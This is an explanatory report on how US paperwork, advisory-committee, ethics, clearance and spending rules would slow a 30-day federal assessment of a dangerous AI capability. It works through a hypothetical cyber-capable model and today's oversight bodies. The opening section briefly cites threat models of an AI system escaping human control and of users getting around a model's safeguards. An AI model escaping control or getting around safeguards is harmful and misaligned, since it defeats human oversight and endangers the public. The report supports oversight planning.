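# US Administrative Rules That Could Slow the Government's Response to an AI Capability Emergency

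## What would the government have to do in the first month of an AI emergency?

An AI capability emergency is a sudden finding that an AI system can do something dangerous, which the government must assess within days or weeks. The finding would most likely concern a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Private companies build these systems, so US officials would start with little first-hand knowledge of what the model could do and would have to learn this from the companies and outside specialists. Most ways of doing so, such as surveys, advisory committees and temporary hiring, are subject to rules that Congress and the agencies wrote for ordinary business.

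*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024), an early paper on the problem, assesses how well the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users who get around a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identifies gaps in the government's preparedness, using an approach drawn from fields like counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where people prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will arrive. A narrower question is how soon the right official could lawfully act if detection worked and the warning reached them on the first day.

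### A thirty-day example

Suppose that on a Monday an AI developer tells the Commerce Department that an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software without human help, and that rival companies may be close to the same ability. Officials want an assessment within 30 days. Counting that Monday as the first day, they have 22 working days, or fewer if a federal holiday falls among them.

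Officials want to question 12 developers, because whether rivals have the same ability matters about as much as the model itself. The government can deal with one company, but if four have the ability, holding back a single model gains little time. Officials also want to consult six outside experts as a group, so that the experts can argue with each other. They want to appoint two engineers who currently work for AI companies, on the theory that the people who know best how to test such a model mostly work for the firms that build them. They want to share classified threat data with these newcomers, such as what foreign hacking groups can already do, and to spend $5 million that nobody budgeted.

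The case is hypothetical but plausible. In June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the episode as a matter for Congress to consider. By September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

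### Who would do the work now

The Monday call would probably go to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattack.

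The office has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after an October 2023 executive order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST (NIST, 2025). It got its current name after a late September 2026 executive order in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) described the change as a rebranding.

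CAISSI has few resources for the job in the example. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the equivalent British body receives. The unbudgeted $5 million would therefore equal half the centre's annual budget. The article also reported that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. An outside expert who joined the assessment in its first week would have little recent public work from the centre to start from.

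The leadership gap goes back to April 2026, when the department reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director while still running NIST, and in November the Associated Press reported that the post still had no permanent director.

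The centre does have access to AI developers' models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The two older agreements continue on updated terms, according to a spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let government evaluators test models before public release. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which matters because a tester learns little about a model's hacking ability from a version that refuses to hack. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements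 allow testing in classified settings.

If the caller is one of the five developers with agreements, testing could start fairly soon. But the agreements are voluntary, and at least seven of the 12 developers in the example would not have one.

### The NSA and the voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency) would also have a claim on the work. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to build a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government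 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting several other officials. The Commerce Department, which takes the call in the example, has only a consulting role, through NIST.

The order's 30-day period is unrelated to the 30 days in the example. The order allows up to 30 days of early access before a release date that the developer picks, while the officials in the example count from a warning, and the developer may have no release date at all. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it. Participation is voluntary, and the President expressly ruled out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance. The Congressional Research Service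 listed the resulting weak points as developers who decline to join, criteria that officials draw too narrowly, and a review too short to find the risks.

It is hard to say how the framework would work in a hurry because the White House has not published it. In August an official said the framework was complete by its deadline but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives some details from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and various officials conduct the review rather than a single office. Officials also encouraged companies to bring in models that are close to release rather than early-stage ones. This fits the example poorly, since a dangerous ability might well appear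 halfway through development. A month later industry sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to engage the government or who would review their models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and noted in mid-October that the text was still secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a further objection to the NSA's position, arguing that the agency's director both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside party with technical expertise can catch a mistake. In the 30-day example, this concentration of authority might save time, because one person could decide in a day whether a model is covered. If the director got it wrong, the harm would come later.

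The White House has become more closely involved in the work since the summer. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The Associated Press article of November, which relied on two unnamed former officials, described a less formal arrangement in which CAISSI's officials had been asked to report to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will influence the findings. Others think the centre might gain standing and money from being nearer the President. They may have a point in an emergency, because several of the approvals that officials would need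 come from the White House.

President Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In early December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor who already knew a company's systems could save officials some days in an emergency, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor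 model safety'*).

The developer's call could thus prompt at least four groups to act: CAISI, the NSA, the two White House offices and the Force. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it names one person to run an urgent assessment.

### Five rules, and who can waive them

Whoever runs it, each of the five things that officials want to do meets a rule.

- The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons, and companies count as persons.
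- The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires charters, public notice and open meetings for groups of outsiders that advise federal officials, which may well describe the six experts.
- Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial stake unless they get a written waiver, and it applies to the two engineers even if they join as special government employees, the temporary category for people expected to serve at most 130 days in a year.
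- Under the rules on classified information, a person normally needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, before seeing any of the threat data.
- The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided, and also from accepting most unpaid work, so an expert who offers to help for nothing does not necessarily solve the budget problem.

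How much flexibility officials have depends on the kind of rule they face. Neither an agency head nor the President can set aside a statute because it is inconvenient. A statute can be waived only if Congress wrote in an exception, and then only by the official Congress named and on the conditions it set. Four of the five rules are based on statutes. Officials can also be prosecuted for breaking some of them, for example by knowingly spending money that Congress has not provided or by working on a matter despite an unwaived financial stake. This risk probably explains much of the caution that outsiders mistake for deliberate delay.

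An agency writes a regulation to carry out a statute, normally after publishing a draft and considering public comments. The regulation also binds the agency itself, a principle that lawyers trace to the Supreme Court's decision in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Officials can use any waivers the regulation contains. The agency can also amend it, and may skip the comment period if it can show "good cause", but it would still have to draft the amendment, put it through legal review and accept some risk of a lawsuit, all within the same 22 working days.

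Internal policy, which includes department manuals, memoranda and sign-off procedures, is the easiest kind of rule to set aside, because the official who issued a policy can usually waive it the same day. Executive orders bind the executive branch, sometimes with the force of law, but the President can change one with a signature. The clearance system rests largely on such orders, so the President has more freedom to change it than the other four rules, although Congress has legislated on parts of it. An executive order cannot override a statute on its own, however. Executive Order 14409 applies only "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so its review process brings no new money and suspends none of the statutes.

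A single step often involves all three kinds. The questions to the 12 developers, for example, need OMB approval under the PRA, and only Congress can remove that requirement. An OMB regulation, 5 CFR 1320, sets the procedure for getting approval, including a shortened review called emergency processing, and OMB can move quickly within those terms. Any extra sign-offs that the Commerce Department adds before a request reaches OMB are policy, and the Secretary of Commerce could drop them on the Monday of the call.

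## Can an agency put the same questions to many AI companies at once?

The officials in the 30-day example want to ask 12 developers whether their models can find and exploit software flaws without human help. They may ask nine of them on the first afternoon, but asking all 12 requires approval from OMB, which ordinarily takes more than three months. A shortened procedure can cut this to days if a senior official requests it and OMB agrees to act quickly.

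The requirement comes from the PRA, which Congress passed in 1980 after decades of complaints about government forms, many of them from small businesses. *How to Fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick, 2025), a paper for the Niskanen Center think tank, traces the threshold of ten to the Federal Reports Act of 1942. The PRA also created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' questions. OIRA is probably better known today for reviewing federal regulations, a job President Reagan gave it soon after its creation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025).

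### What counts as a collection of information

OMB's regulation under the Act, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), requires approval for a "collection of information". The term covers identical questions and identical reporting or record-keeping requirements, whether compliance is voluntary or compulsory. CAISSI works with industry by consent, but that does not exempt its questions from the Act.

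The regulation also applies regardless of format. It covers questionnaires, contracts, interview guides, telephone requests and other oral communications, so an official who calls 12 companies and reads from the same script is conducting a collection. "Persons" include individuals, universities and state governments as well as companies. Federal employees acting in their jobs generally do not count, so officials can ask any number of other agencies the same questions, unless they want the answers for general statistics.

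### The ordinary timetable

An agency that wants to question ten or more persons goes through five steps.

1. An office that is independent of the staff who want the information reviews the questions, considers whether the agency needs the answers, and estimates how many hours people will spend on them.
2. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments for 60 days.
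3. The agency considers the comments, sends the questions to OIRA with a certificate that they are necessary and do not duplicate information it could reasonably get elsewhere, and publishes another notice. The public then has 30 days to comment to OMB.
4. OIRA approves the questions, orders changes or refuses. It has 60 days from receiving the request or from the publication of the notice, whichever is later, and must leave at least 30 of those days for comments.
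5. If OIRA approves, it assigns a control number, valid for up to three years. The agency must display the number on the questionnaire and tell recipients that they need not answer a request without one.

*Public Printing and Documents*, the U.S. Code title that contains the Act, lets an agency infer approval if OIRA has not decided after 60 days. The agency may then get a control number and collect the information for up to a year. But Mechanick, who used to work in OIRA's front office, writes that in practice the office can run past the limit and no court will enforce it.

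In the example, the assessment is due on day 30, before even the first comment period would end. Suppose the Commerce Department had its questions ready on the Monday of the call and sent the first notice to the Federal Register that day. Publication usually takes three business days, so the 60-day comment period would end on about day 64. If the department then sent everything to OIRA immediately, the 30-day period would end on about day 97, and OIRA could legally take until day 127.

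In practice, requests take longer, generally six to nine months from drafting to approval, according to a 2012 study by Stuart Shapiro that Mechanick cites. Public comment periods account for part of that time, but agencies also add layers of internal review, which Mechanick thinks often cause more delay. At OIRA, one desk officer reads an ordinary request. If the questions might conflict with the administration's priorities, a political appointee gets involved and OIRA is likely to consult the White House policy councils. A questionnaire about dangerous AI abilities would almost certainly get that higher-level review.

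### What happens if the agency does not wait

An agency that sends out its questions without approval violates the Act. Under what the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) calls the "public protection" provision, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a request that lacks a valid control number, or that fails to tell people they may ignore a request without one. A company can raise this as a complete defence at any time, before the agency or in court. The protection does not cover duties that a statute itself imposes, such as filing a tax return.

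This is a serious problem for a compulsory demand, because a developer with something to hide could decline to answer and the government could not punish it. The provision has much less effect on a voluntary request, since developers were already free to refuse and those that want to help can still answer.

An agency that simply sent the email would be breaking the law, and OMB reports violations of the Act to Congress each year. Lawsuits are rare, although some have succeeded. Incentives inside the agency are probably a stronger deterrent. Mechanick points out that an official who sends an exempt question through the full process will almost certainly face no reprimand, while one who wrongly calls a question exempt may get into serious trouble. Agency lawyers therefore tend to read the exceptions narrowly. In 2016, OMB explained that agencies could generally watch people try out a website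 without going through the Act's process, but some agency officials kept insisting on the process for years, so OMB issued another memorandum in 2024.

### Counting to ten

The threshold depends on how many persons an agency asks, regardless of how many reply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the count covers any 12-month period, so officials cannot stay below the threshold by questioning nine developers this week and the remaining three next month.

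Limiting the questions to nine companies may not be enough, because the count also includes any independent entity, such as a separately incorporated subsidiary or affiliate, to which a recipient can reasonably be expected to pass them. If two of the nine developers would each have to forward the questions to a separately incorporated research subsidiary, the total is 11. Individuals count too, so sending the same questions to six outside experts would raise the total from nine to 15. A company's own employees do not add to the total, so 30 engineers answering for one developer count as one person.

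The regulation also presumes that a request to "all or a substantial majority of an industry" involves ten or more persons. Few companies build frontier AI systems, and if the 12 developers in the example make up the whole industry, nine of them are three quarters of it, which could well be a substantial majority. A presumption can normally be rebutted with contrary evidence, and an agency with a list of nine unaffiliated companies could reasonably argue that nine is fewer than ten. But the department's lawyers would need to be comfortable with that argument before anyone sent the questions, which could take several days.

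Questioning a smaller group avoids most of these difficulties. On the first day, CAISSI could ask the five developers with which it has testing agreements the same questions without OMB approval, as long as it had not asked anyone else those questions in the past year and the developers' affiliates did not bring the total to ten. The answers would not cover the other seven, but officials could apply for approval to question them while the first answers came in.

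### Ways to ask without approval

The regulation excludes several kinds of inquiry, and some of them would help.

The exclusion that best fits CAISSI's work covers facts that an agency's employee or agent obtains by direct observation, along with unscripted conversation connected with the observation. Testers who run a hacking test on a model are observing what it does, and running the same test on 12 models does not involve questioning any company. Direct observation is also better evidence than a developer's answers, since the developer may not have tried hard enough to find the ability being tested. But officials would have to ask each developer for access to its model, and whether 12 identical requests for access count as requests for information is debatable. The regulation also excludes "samples of products or of any other physical objects", but that may not apply to a model, which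 is software. Officials also can't observe a model that a developer is still training and will not share.

Officials may also put a question to a single person, or ask each company different questions. Only identical questions trigger the Act, so a CAISI scientist can hold 12 separate conversations and base each follow-up question on the company's previous answers. But this makes the companies harder to compare. If one describes its model's success on a standard set of hacking exercises and another talks generally about its safeguards, officials cannot tell which is further along, which is what they wanted to learn by asking all 12.

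Public meetings are exempt. So are general requests for comments in the Federal Register, if people can respond without supplying specific information about themselves. Neither would work here, because no developer would describe an unreleased model's hacking ability in public.

The Act also exempts civil and administrative investigations, but only after the agency has opened a case file, or its equivalent, on a particular party. An inquiry into a category of companies or an entire industry is still covered. To question 12 developers this way, an agency would need 12 case files and a legal basis for each, such as a suspected violation of a law it enforces. A developer that found a worrying ability in its own model and reported it has not obviously violated any law. CAISI is also poorly suited to investigating companies because it works through voluntary agreements.

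The NSA may be freer to ask such questions. The Act does not apply to collections during "the conduct of intelligence activities", as defined in Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, or during certain work to protect government communications. It is less clear whether asking US companies about their own products would qualify. The case for exempting an NSA request for help understanding a foreign hacking threat would be stronger than the case for exempting a general survey of the American AI industry. The exemption depends on the activity, so it would not cover a Commerce Department collection just because the NSA was also involved.

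The most tempting gap in the Act involves the national laboratories. The Act's definition of an agency excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production ...". Some of these laboratories have strong computing and security staff, and one could put the same questions to 12 developers for its own research.

But the Commerce Department could not avoid the approval requirement by having a laboratory send its questionnaire. An agency needs approval for any collection it "conducts or sponsors", and it sponsors a collection if it contracts with someone to collect the information, causes another agency to do so, or brings about the same result in similar ways. If CAISSI wrote the questions and asked a laboratory to send them, OMB would treat the questions as CAISSI's. The same clause prevents three agencies from avoiding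 approval by dividing the 12 developers among themselves under a common plan. A university with a federal grant, however, can survey developers without approval unless the agency specifically requested the survey or the grant's terms require the agency to approve it.

Officials should also check whether another agency already has the answers. Under the U.S. Code, OMB can direct one agency to share information it has collected with another, unless some other law forbids it. Staff who receive the information face the same penalties for leaking it as the staff who collected it.

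### Emergency processing

If officials still need identical answers from all 12 developers, they can ask for emergency processing, whether or not the President has declared an emergency. Under *Emergency processing*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency head, the senior official responsible for the PRA, or someone designated by either must first make a written determination. For CAISSI, that would mean the Secretary of Commerce or the department's senior official.

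The determination must show that the agency needs the answers before the ordinary time limits would expire and that the collection is essential to its mission. It must also show that the agency cannot reasonably follow the ordinary process for at least one of three reasons: following it is reasonably likely to cause public harm, an unanticipated event has occurred, or following it is reasonably likely to disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a statutory or court-ordered deadline. A sudden finding that a model can attack widely used software seems to satisfy both the public harm and unanticipated event grounds. I expect more argument over whether the collection is essential to the agency's mission, since testing frontier AI systems is a small part of the Commerce Department's work, though it is most of CAISSI's.

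The agency also sets the deadline for a decision, and OMB must approve or refuse the request by then, provided that the date is consistent with the purposes of the Act. OIRA makes the decision for OMB. In the ordinary process, OMB's silence after 60 days counts as approval. The U.S. Code contains no such rule for emergency requests, so an agency whose deadline passes without an answer still has no control number and has to follow up by phone.

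OMB can shorten or waive the public comment periods. It can also waive the Federal Register notice, which matters here because publishing one would reveal the government's concerns to everyone, including foreign hacking groups. The agency still has to show that it took all practicable steps to consult interested agencies and members of the public about reducing the burden. In the example, a few calls to the developers' legal teams might be enough.

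Under the regulation, an emergency approval's control number is valid for at most 90 days after OMB receives the request, but the statute allows 180 days. Congress raised the statutory limit from 90 days in February 1996, about six months after OMB issued the regulation, and OMB has not updated the regulation to match. Agencies routinely ask for 180 days. Either limit is long enough for a 30-day assessment, but officials who wanted regular updates from the developers would have to start the ordinary approval process almost immediately.

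Past requests give some idea of the pace, and of how loosely agencies use the word "emergency".

- On 30 July 2025 the Justice Department published an emergency request to reinstate its form for claims under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which pays people whom the nuclear weapons programme made ill. The Department of Justice's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gave the public until 11 August to comment and asked OMB to act within ten days after that. The whole process would take up to 22 days from publication.
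- The Federal Railroad Administration asked OMB to authorise one collection seven days after publishing its notice, for a period of 180 days, in its *Agency Request for Emergency Processing of Collection of Information*.
- On 23 May 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency asked for the "maximum 6-month extension" of its approval to collect air pollution data from states. The approval had lapsed on 31 January, because the agency had expected a new rule to replace it and the rule never came. The letter is Tardif (2025), *Emergency Extension of the Information Collection Request*.

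None of these agencies was facing a sudden danger, and the pollution request came from an agency that had let its paperwork expire. An AI capability emergency would be a much better reason than any of these agencies had. The Justice Department's timetable would still be too slow for the example, since it would leave about a week for developers to reply and officials to read the answers. The department would have to ask for something closer to the railroad agency's seven days, or less.

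On a fast but realistic schedule, staff could draft the questions and supporting documents on Monday and Tuesday, and the Secretary could sign the determination on Wednesday morning. The request has to reach OMB by noon, because OMB treats anything that arrives later as received on the next business day. The department asks for a decision by Friday. If OMB approves, the department sends the questions that afternoon, on day 5, and with a ten-day deadline the answers arrive by day 15.

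Two requirements could delay this schedule. OMB does not normally approve a collection that requires a written reply in less than 30 days unless the agency demonstrates a substantial need. That limit may not apply here, because a voluntary request arguably requires nothing and the emergency provision allows a collection to proceed without complying with the rest of the Act, but it would be sensible to justify the ten-day deadline in the request to OMB anyway. The agency also cannot promise confidentiality without authority in a statute or regulation, and if it requires trade secrets it must show that it has procedures to protect them. Developers would want a promise of confidentiality before they described an unreleased model, so the agency's lawyers should settle what it can offer before the questions go out.

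An agency can still face legal challenges after it gets emergency approval. In early 2024 the Energy Department dropped an emergency survey of bitcoin miners after a legal backlash from the industry. Mechanick cites this as a case in which agency lawyers, who are usually cautious, were willing to push an aggressive reading of the Act because they thought a problem was urgent. Developers who had reported a danger themselves would probably be less likely to sue than the miners were, but a rival that resented the inquiry might still sue. The department's best protection would be a clear written account of the unanticipated event.

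### Generic clearances and the 2024 reporting proposal

An agency that expects to ask similar questions repeatedly can get a single approval for all of them, called a "generic clearance." The overall plan goes through both comment periods and OIRA's review once. The agency then sends each set of questions directly to OIRA, with no further public comment, and Mechanick puts that review at ten business days. Surveys about the quality of government services can use a faster version, in which they are approved automatically if OIRA doesn't respond within five business days.

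According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA designed generic clearances for collections that are voluntary, impose little burden and raise no substantive policy issues. They also suit cases where an agency cannot know the details until shortly before it asks. An AI questionnaire fits that last case very well but is poorly suited to the condition about policy issues. Advance approval of a question set is still attractive, because a generic clearance that already covered AI developers would cut the wait from months to two weeks.

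The Commerce Department already has something close to this. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, surveys American industries under a generic clearance numbered 0694-0119. The surveys can be compulsory because they rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence purposes. The bureau used to seek approval for each survey, but it switched to a generic clearance because separate approvals could take considerable time, according to a notice on the American Economic Association's website. In its 2025 request to extend the clearance, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the bureau estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in total.

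The bureau has used these powers on AI developers before. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing powerful AI models or planned to. On 11 September that year it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register 2024). The proposal carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and covered any company that planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a set size.

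Each company would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons or find and exploit software flaws. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the questions and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

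The burden would have been small. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, roughly two months of one person's time. The bureau planned to collect the reports under its existing clearance without changing that clearance's overall burden estimate. The PRA would have applied even if fewer than ten companies qualified, because a reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability always counts as reaching at least ten persons.

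The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised, and *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the executive order behind it "now-repealed". If the rule had taken effect, officials taking the Monday call would have had recent filings from most of the 12 developers, with safety test results, and could have sent clarifying questions with a seven-day deadline. But a quarterly report can be three months old, and it would not include a dangerous ability that had emerged since.

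### Is the review worth the delay?

The main complaint about the PRA is that its public comment periods cause long delays and attract hardly any comments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, estimated from a sample of collections approved in May 2004 that about 7 percent of the 60-day notices had drawn any comment. Shapiro's figure for 2012 was 8.7 percent. He also estimated that OMB improves a few hundred out of a few thousand collections a year. Mechanick, who reports these figures, argues that the greatest harm is hard to measure, since agencies that cannot wait for approval often give up on the information and decide without it.

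Mechanick nevertheless wants to keep OIRA's review, because OIRA sees what every agency is asking and can catch duplication that no single agency would notice. It found that Customs and the Coast Guard were both collecting data from the same ships on arrival and departure, and has worked with Customs to remove the overlap. It also noticed that 95 percent of truck drivers' inspection reports recorded no defects, and the regulator then dropped the requirement to file no-defect reports. AI developers could easily face the same duplication as the ships. In an emergency, CAISI, the NSA and the Bureau of Industry and Security might each send the same 12 companies a slightly different questionnaire in the same week, and the engineers best able to contain the problem would have to answer them. OMB can prevent this by naming one agency to collect the information for all of them.

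Some reformers would raise the threshold above ten respondents. Mechanick opposes this. One of his examples is a demand for information from every major AI company in the country, which could be extremely important and burdensome but would fall below a threshold of 50. Burden is the weaker concern, since the 2024 estimate suggests that a large developer could handle the hours without much trouble. The better reason for White House review is that such a request could commit the government to a position on AI that the rest of the administration does not share.

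He would rather change the procedure. He would replace the two comment periods with a single 30-day period and let OMB waive comments on any grounds that allow an agency to skip them for a regulation, including "good cause". Courts have interpreted that standard many times, so agencies could better predict whether a novel case would qualify. He would also let OIRA create a five-business-day track for requests that are clearly voluntary and need no statistical review.

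A single comment period would not help much in the 30-day example, since approval would still take about two months. The voluntary track could help a great deal, because it would take five of the 22 working days and would not require anyone to declare the matter urgent. But the request must be clearly voluntary, which may be hard to establish. Shapiro observed that many people treat a voluntary request from the government as compulsory, and a developer that needs export licences from the Commerce Department may not feel free to ignore the department's questions.

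Inquiries can also be slow for reasons other than procedure. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, critics blamed OMB review for the failure of the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission to finish their investigations of the oil and gas industries, and Congress exempted independent regulators from that review. The Federal Trade Commission said the change made no significant difference to the speed of its investigations. In 1980, the PRA brought independent regulators back under OMB review, though a commission can now override an OMB refusal by majority vote.

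## Can officials consult a group of outside experts in private?

Officials can consult outside experts in private as long as each expert gives only an individual opinion. In the 30-day example, CAISI could telephone all six experts on the first afternoon, and could probably bring them together for a day to debate. If it wants a joint recommendation from the group, the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies, and at the ordinary pace the group could not lawfully meet until about day 29. Exceptions can cut the wait to a few days, but the most useful ones are available only to the President, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence.

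Congress passed the Act in 1972, when agencies had many committees and critics suspected that industries were using them to influence policy out of public view. In the findings in the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), Congress accepted that committees often provide useful expert advice. But it wanted agencies to create new ones only when they were essential, and to keep the public informed about their members, activities and cost. The Act also calls for safeguards to keep appointing officials and special interests from dictating a committee's advice.

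### What makes a group an advisory committee

The Act covers any committee, panel, task force "or other similar group" that the President or an agency establishes or "utilizes" to get advice or recommendations. The definition sets no minimum size or duration, so a panel of six that exists for a month can qualify. Lawyers interpret the definition mostly through three court decisions, all from disputes about the White House or the Justice Department.

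In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that the Justice Department did not have to open to the public an American Bar Association committee that it regularly consulted about possible federal judges. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had argued that it did, because the department was "utilizing" the committee. The justices did not believe Congress had meant the word literally, since it would then cover a President who consulted his own political party before choosing a Cabinet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) now treats a committee as "utilized" only if federal officials exercise "actual management or control" over it.

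This leaves officials free to ask an existing private body for views it already holds. On the first day of an emergency, CAISI could call the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several large AI developers founded in 2023. The drawback is that the Forum's members include companies whose models officials would be assessing.

*Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993) concerned a health care reform task force chaired by Hillary Clinton and the much larger working group that did its research. The federal appeals court in Washington treated the First Lady as a government official, so the task force was exempt because all its members were officials. The working group included temporary employees and consultants, and the court sent the question of whether it was exempt back to the trial judge. It said that a group generally falls under the Act if it has an organised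 structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and if officials want its advice as a group. A consultant does not become a member by attending one meeting of officials, but may by doing everything the members do.

The same court narrowed this last point in *In re Cheney* (2005). Vice President Cheney led a group of officials that drafted an energy policy in 2001, and two advocacy groups alleged that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The judges held that an outsider is a member only if the President has given that person a vote in the committee's decisions or a veto over them. Influence alone, however great, is not enough. The court was partly protecting the President's ability to get confidential advice, so courts might be less lenient with a Commerce Department group.

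The six experts in the example would fall under the Act if officials asked them for a joint recommendation. CAISI would have chosen them, the membership would be fixed, and they would advise as a group on one question. Calling the meetings a workshop or leaving the experts unpaid would not change this.

### Setting up a committee from a standing start

The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees federal advisory committees through its Committee Management Secretariat. It overhauled its committee regulation in 2001, partly in response to court decisions (GSA, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2001). It rewrote the regulation again in December 2025 as part of the administration's deregulation drive, and the new version took effect the day it was published (GSA, *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities*, 2025). A month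 later the head of the agency signed a formal ratification, which GSA published "out of an abundance of caution" (GSA, 2026).

The most important change for an emergency is that two notice periods fell from 15 calendar days to seven. Many older guides to FACA still list 15. An agency now goes through six steps to create a new committee.

1. The agency head approves a written determination that the committee is essential and that no other committee or government source can already supply the advice. It must cover the expected cost, the criteria for choosing members and a list of the agency's other committees.
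2. The agency sends the determination to the Secretariat, with a copy to OMB. It then waits until the Secretariat either gives an opinion or confirms that it will not give one. The regulation sets no deadline for this.
3. The agency publishes the determination and any opinion from the Secretariat in the Federal Register, at least seven days before it files the committee's charter.
4. The agency files the charter, which describes the committee's objectives, duties, cost and expected number of meetings. Copies go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, among others. The committee may not meet or take any action before this.
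5. The agency appoints members who represent a fair balance of viewpoints, checks them for conflicts of interest, and designates a federal officer who must attend every meeting and may end it.
6. The agency publishes a notice of the first meeting at least seven days ahead.

On a fast schedule, the Secretary of Commerce would approve the determination on Friday, day 5, and the Secretariat would reply by day 10. The notice announcing the committee would appear in the Federal Register on day 15, and the department would file the charter on day 22. If the meeting notice were published the same day, the experts could meet on day 29, one day before the assessment is due. The regulation does not expressly forbid publishing the meeting notice a week earlier, alongside the committee notice, so the department might try that to move the meeting up to day 22.

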